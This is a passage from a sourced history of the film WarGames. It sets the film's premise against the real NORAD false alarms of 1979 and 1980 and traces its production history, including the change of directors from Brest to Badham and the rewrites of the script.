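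The tape points to November 1979. Lasker's version matches the mistaken press reports, as it would if he got it from the news. Officials disclosed the alert the next day, a Saturday, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). Cronkite normally worked on weekdays, so he probably reported it no earlier than Monday 12 November. He presented the CBS Evening News (1979) two days before the alert and again on 16 November.

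A date of November 1979 is hard to reconcile with the script, because the writers would already have needed a plot in which a boy's game deceives the military. Parkes dates the initial script to 1980, and Kaplan puts the meeting with Ware in that year too. They could have been working on an outline in 1979, or Lasker may have seen a report on the alarms of June 1980 that also mentioned the tape. Cronkite was still on the programme that June, and as late as March 1981, when he introduced CBS Evening News' *Special Report* (1981) on nuclear tests. June 1980 fits the script's progress better, but only the broadcast itself could settle the matter.

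If Lasker combined the two episodes, so did Robert Gates, later defense secretary. Gates wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and that an exercise tape had caused the false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The tape caused the November alarm, but the hour and the number of missiles fit 3 June much better.

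The Air Force Historical Foundation, which dates *WarGames* to 1980, says the November incident inspired the film, and Gizmodo quotes the historian Michael Warner as saying the film adapted the incident. In Lasker's account, the writers already had their plot and needed to hear that it was plausible. The incident may still have influenced later drafts, since in the finished film, as in the incident, a simulated attack appears on NORAD's live screens.

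### Who controlled the missiles

The real NORAD could not have launched a nuclear missile. It assessed warnings and passed its conclusions to SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and an alternate centre in Maryland. SAC had the bombers and the land-based missiles, and the president decided whether to use them. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from that of responding. They had found nobody in the military who disagreed, though they admitted that there had been little formal study of it. They also insisted that, although the military depended on computers, "we are not controlled by them".

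*WarGames* gives both jobs to one machine in one room. This is the film's largest departure from what the writers could have learned at Cheyenne Mountain, and the plot largely depends on it. David's telephone call has to connect him to the computer that controls the missiles, and Beringer has to be in the room with that computer when it is about to fire them. The nearest real equivalent was the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was then in development. According to the National Security Archive, it could launch a semi-automatic strike if the leadership stopped responding and nuclear bombs were going off. Even in that system, a few officers in a bunker had to take the last step.

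### The war room and WOPR

Lasker told MEL Magazine that NORAD's command post "wasn't anywhere near as exciting as the war room in WarGames". The film-makers built their own for a million dollars, according to SciFlicks, which also calls it the most expensive set built up to that time. The claim about the record is hard to believe, given the Roman epics of the 1960s. Twelve large screens covered one wall, and the room had 84 smaller video screens. Mental Floss explains that the crew filmed all the pictures live on the set, so twelve projectors and every video screen had to stay synchronised with the camera. An Apple II, a home computer, controlled them.

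Colin Cantwell produced the maps and missile tracks. His team drew them with Hewlett-Packard computers on a monochrome display and photographed each frame several times through different colour filters. A frame took about a minute, and the work took seven months. Projectors showed the finished film on the screens during shooting, so the actors could see the attack they were reacting to.

Badham came up with the name WOPR because he found the name of the actual American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, boring and uninformative. He liked that WOPR sounded like both the Whopper hamburger and something going "whop". According to SciFlicks, NORAD's central processor in the late 1970s was called BURGR. This seems to be a joke mistaken for fact, since Hart and Goldwater call the system 427M and their detailed list of its parts contains no BURGR.

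They also make it sound much less advanced than WOPR. The military had conceived the system in 1968 but brought it into use only in 1979, and one of its message-routing devices was 20 years old. The senators complained that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules that applied to an office buying a payroll computer. The WOPR prop also looked old-fashioned, because the designer Geoffrey Kirkland based it on early tabulating machines and military furniture. A crew member sat inside it and typed on another Apple II.

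When the film opened in 1983, every major American news organisation asked government and military officials whether such a thing could happen, according to the historian Stephanie Schulte, whom Mandel quotes. Neither WIRED's history nor MEL Magazine's includes a public reply from NORAD or the Air Force that year. They record only General Vessey's answer, which he gave to Reagan in private. William Lord, an Air Force officer stationed near Cheyenne Mountain a few years after the film came out, told WIRED that he had wondered where the Air Force could get displays like those in the film's war room: "If it really can look like this, why doesn't it?"

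## Two directors and the rewriting of the script

Once Lasker and Parkes had a complete script, Leonard Goldberg, the executive producer who had backed them since 1979, began showing it to studios. Most executives couldn't follow the technology. Goldberg remembers that they asked whether it was science fiction and that he told them it was "probably science fact". According to Mental Floss, he says only United Artists, which MGM had bought in 1981, received it well. That leaves out Universal, which had the project first and paid for some of its development. Goldberg may be thinking only of the search after Universal withdrew.

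Universal put the film into turnaround, giving up its own plans and letting another studio buy the rights. FictionMachine's *the only winning move wargames 1983* (2016) dates this to the middle of 1982 and says that Universal had grown wary of Goldberg's request for $8 million. According to Cody, in *WarGames (1983) Revisited*, $8 million was the most Universal would spend, and United Artists eventually gave the film $12 million. Cody's version explains the move better, although changing directors and reshooting scenes would have raised any budget. United Artists was also careful with its money, cancelling the production twice before it and Goldberg settled on a figure.

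Badham gave another reason in a 2008 interview with the film site MovieWeb. He said Universal didn't believe anybody was interested in computers and dismissed the script as a kids' movie. He wasn't involved with the film at the time, so this is hearsay, but it matches what Goldberg says about the studios in general. Executives who doubted the film had an audience would also have worried about its budget.

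### Brest's version

The first director, Martin Brest, was known for *Going in Style* (1979), which AllMovie's *Martin Brest* describes as a melancholy comedy. He liked the script of *WarGames*, but accounts disagree about when he joined. According to Mental Floss and Cody, United Artists chose him. If FictionMachine's date for Universal's withdrawal is right, that would have been in the second half of 1982. WIRED's history has him hired after the project stalled in early 1982. Brest told Variety in 2023 that he had worked on the film full time for a year and a half, which would mean he started in 1981.

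The latest of these dates is the least likely. Colin Cantwell's team needed seven months to make the maps and missile tracks for the war room, and the film was ready for Cannes on 7 May 1983, so the team is unlikely to have started much after mid-1982. Badham credits Brest with preparing this material, so Brest was probably at work before United Artists took over. He ought to know how long he spent on the film, but he was speaking forty years later.

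According to Mental Floss, Brest began a new draft with Lasker and Parkes as soon as he got the job. He wanted a dark thriller and they wanted something lighter, so they argued constantly about the story. Then, at the end of one telephone call, Brest told them to try it their way. Parkes took this as a bad sign: "If they're not fighting with us, we're fired." About half an hour later their agent rang to say they were off the film, which Parkes remembers as "extraordinarily painful".

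Cody describes the writers being pushed out more gradually. Goldberg had made them co-producers so they could sit in on script meetings, but Brest wanted somebody else to do the rewriting and rejected whatever they offered. They eventually lost both their place at the meetings and the co-producer title. Parkes's account is first-hand and Cody gives no source, but the two accounts conflict mainly over whether the pair were still writing. Lasker remembers that they finished a draft during this period and that nobody read it, which suggests they were.

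Brest continued working on the script with Walon Green, who had co-written the western *The Wild Bunch*. Cody says that Brest considered making David a college student and possibly ending the film with a real nuclear war. An older David would have been closer to David Scott Lewis, who was in college when the writers met him. The war would have changed the film far more, because Joshua would have learned the lesson of tic-tac-toe too late to save anybody. Brest had evidently dropped the college idea by the time he started shooting, because his footage included David breaking into the high school's computer.

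### Why Brest left

Brest filmed in Seattle and then went back to Los Angeles to continue. United Artists replaced him after twelve days of shooting according to the film channel TCM, two weeks according to Cody, and three weeks according to Brest. Badham told Simon that Brest had shot about two weeks' worth of film in Seattle. These figures may all describe the same period, since twelve shooting days make two six-day weeks and the move to Los Angeles could have extended the period into a third week.

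Goldberg says the studio found the footage "rather simple, not very exciting". He passed this on to Brest, and then the studio asked for a new director. Goldberg was taken aback because this had never happened to him before. Badham, who watched the footage soon afterwards, thought it was too dark. A studio that expected an adventure about teenagers might have found the same scenes both dull and too dark.

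In the Variety interview, Brest said that shortly before production he fell out over control of the film with one of the producers who had developed the script, someone more used to television, "where the director is a bricklayer, essentially". The description fits Goldberg, who had made his name with television series such as *Charlie's Angels*. If Brest did mean him, Goldberg left the quarrel out of his own account, in which the studio made the decision and it surprised him. AllMovie also blames a row with the producers, but places it on the set.

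Badham is a useful witness because he had no part in any of this. He told MovieWeb that Brest and the producers had squabbled a lot and that they then disliked what they saw from the first couple of weeks. So both explanations are probably true. A director already on bad terms with his producers would have had few defenders when the studio complained about his footage.

Brest took Matthew Broderick and Ally Sheedy, who played David and Jennifer, for a walk and told them he was leaving. They were afraid of losing their parts, and Broderick says some supporting actors did lose theirs. Brest stayed calm and assured them they would keep their jobs and the film would still be good. AllMovie says Hollywood virtually blacklisted him for nearly two years, apart from an acting job in *Fast Times at Ridgemont High*. He must have done that job before he lost *WarGames*, since *Fast Times* was in cinemas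 by August 1982. He returned as a director with *Beverly Hills Cop* in 1984.

Much of Brest's work stayed in *WarGames*. Badham called the research and preparation "just exquisite", particularly the research into what might happen at NORAD and the work of filming it for the war-room screens. He also thought Brest's version would have been "really interesting".

According to Badham, at least two of the scenes Brest shot survive in the film. In one, David stops at a payphone after escaping from NORAD. In the other, he asks Malvin and Jim for advice and learns about back doors. Malvin keeps interrupting and Jim tells him off for it, making the scene one of the funniest in the film. It is therefore hard to believe that everything Brest shot was grim.

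### The unread draft

Badham was partway through a ten-week sound mix for *Blue Thunder* when his agent called to say that United Artists was in trouble with a film. The agent had already told the studio that Badham wouldn't be interested, but Badham asked to read the script. The studio promised him two weeks to prepare, then pressed him so hard that he was shooting on the fourth day. He turned over the sign on Brest's old office door, which told people to knock, and wrote on the back an invitation to come in anytime.

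In both of his 2008 interviews, Badham says he loved the script as soon as he read it. But in Mental Floss's account, he thought the shooting script was too long and had too many contributors, and he called Lasker to ask whether another version existed. Lasker told him that he and Parkes had turned in a second draft that nobody had read, and that Goldberg had a copy. "I'd rather get it from you," Badham replied. He judged it "by far the best" version and asked Goldberg to bring the writers back. If he had been happy with the shooting script, he would have had little reason to ask for another just before filming, so in the 2008 interviews he may have been praising the story or mixing up the two scripts.

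This second draft can't be the one Lasker was writing when John Lennon died in December 1980, although he calls that "our second draft" too, because Brest probably hadn't joined yet. The writers may have started counting again once a studio was paying for the work, making the script Goldberg sold the first draft and their revision under Brest the second. However they counted, the draft Badham rescued was a late one, written after at least some of the arguments with Brest, and it may have kept changes Brest had asked for.

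Cody describes the final shooting script as a mixture of the writers' original, new revisions and some of Green's contributions. Green has no credit on the film, and none of these accounts identifies a scene or line as his. TCM lists him under the screenplay, but it lists the cinematographer, William Fraker, there too, so the entry is weak evidence.

Lasker and Parkes kept rewriting throughout the shoot. Their largest change was to expand the role of Jennifer, which they had meant to be small. Broderick and Sheedy were so good together that the writers added Jennifer to existing scenes and gave more time to her friendship with David.

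Even so, Badham thought the film lacked a quiet moment between David and Jennifer. Goldberg said the story becomes a "rollercoaster" after they leave Falken's house. He and Badham asked a friend, Tom Mankiewicz, for help. Mankiewicz had worked on *Superman* and several James Bond films. In one day he wrote the scene by the water, in which David regrets that he never learned to swim, Jennifer regrets that she will never appear on television, and they kiss. Goldberg thinks they paid him with a washer-dryer. Mankiewicz remembered writing more than one scene that the film used.

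The writers also learned from an actor on the set. In MovieWeb's *The super-producer talks about the film he co-wrote 25 years ago*, Parkes recalls that Dabney Coleman, who played McKittrick, said he didn't understand what he was doing in the scene where McKittrick proposes taking the men out of the loop. The question of who should launch the missiles had come out of the writers' research, and Parkes answered with a long analysis of generations, computers and the human chain of command. Coleman had already understood all that. He wanted to know whether McKittrick was in a hurry, and suggested that the character had three minutes to say something startling before he lost his audience. Parkes says he has come back to that lesson about how someone would argue the point in a meeting ever since.

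### Changing Jennifer's grade

Early in the film, David brings Jennifer to his bedroom, connects his computer to the school's and offers to improve her grade. This was the first of Brest's footage that Badham saw. The actors were very serious, and he couldn't work out what was bothering him. Driving home, he realised, stopped at a phone booth and rang Goldberg. "They're not having any fun!" he said. He thought they looked like people in a "dark and evil terrorist conspiracy", whereas a boy who could really do this would be wildly excited to show it to a girl.

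Badham reshot this scene first. He messed up David's room and hung underpants on a lampshade, so that Broderick had to tidy up in front of a girl who had never been there before. He wanted Sheedy to be frightened the way people are on a rollercoaster. But both actors still expected to lose their jobs, and they came onto the stage "stiff as boards". After a dozen or so takes, Badham made them race him round the sound stage and said the loser would have to sing to the crew. Badham, who was about twenty years older, lost and sang "The Happy Wanderer". By his account, the take used in the film came soon afterwards.

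He also had to satisfy the studio's executives. He told MovieWeb that he had held back the early takes because the studio wanted to see a complete improvement the next day, not a slight one. When the executives saw the new version, they came to the stage beaming.

Badham says the scene changed through the performances, the props and the mood on the set, and he doesn't mention any new lines. If the dialogue stayed much the same, the scene as written could be played as light or grave, and Brest had not needed to rewrite it to make it grave. Badham is describing footage he replaced, so he has good reason to stress the contrast. But the executives' reaction supports his main point, that the studio had wanted a lighter film.

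### A darker David

Mental Floss says that the writers wanted a lighter tone than Brest did, but Badham did more than restore their original version. Parkes told MovieWeb in 2008 that Broderick's David was more accessible than the character he and Lasker first wrote, who was edgier and "a little more alienated". Badham and Broderick had turned him into "a nice kid who's an enthusiast". Parkes thinks this helped the film enormously, and he wonders whether he and Lasker had been writing towards an "untrue stereotype" of people who liked computers.

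Lewis remembers the same difference. He told Fisher that the David of the original screenplay was more like Neo in *The Matrix* or Elliot in *Mr. Robot*, a good person with something darker about him. The screenplay also went into much more detail about hacking, until the director decided that audiences wouldn't understand what they were seeing. Lewis doesn't say which director, and it isn't clear which draft he means, but he told VentureBeat in 2008 that the screenplay included space-based weapons. The writers had abandoned those before they settled on NORAD, so he may well be describing a script from before Brest's time, in which case the writers themselves had made David darker.

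Badham says that Brest saw David as a boy rebelling against his parents and "stewing inside". This is very close to the alienated David whom Parkes says he and Lasker created, and even closer to the juvenile delinquent of *The Genius*, so Brest may have been more faithful to their first idea of the character than Badham was. The writers could still have disliked Brest's version, because an alienated boy can be the hero of a fairly light adventure, and they and Brest were arguing about the story as well as about David.

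Badham wasn't making a comedy either. He told Simon that the script begins as fun, turns into adventure and danger, and then becomes "really chilling". In an interview with *American Film* that TCM quotes, he said that people who hand authority to computers may end up not knowing "who's the servant and who's the master". The film opens with the missile silo scene, and David doesn't appear for about fifteen minutes. Badham's lightness is mostly in David's early scenes, where it makes the boy likeable before he does any harm.

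Lewis prefers the film's David, but he complained to VentureBeat that the film-makers "made it cute", for instance by giving the computer a voice that no real hacker needed. He still considered WarGames the most accurate film about hacking.

Parkes later had doubts of his own. Robertson, in *The co-writer of WarGames says he didn't anticipate the dark side*, reports that in 2017 Parkes thought the film had been right that IBM, the telephone company and the government would not be the ones to change the world. But he hadn't anticipated the dark side of hacking, and Robertson writes that David Lightman has left him a complicated legacy. In a 1983 review for the magazine *Starlog*, the novelist Robert Bloch praised the film highly but saw nothing heroic in David, a young man who treats lying and cheating as part of a game. The criticism applies more to Badham's David than to the writers' first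 one. Badham's David breaks into computers to impress a girl and plainly enjoys himself, and fewer viewers would have wanted to be the alienated boy of the earlier version.
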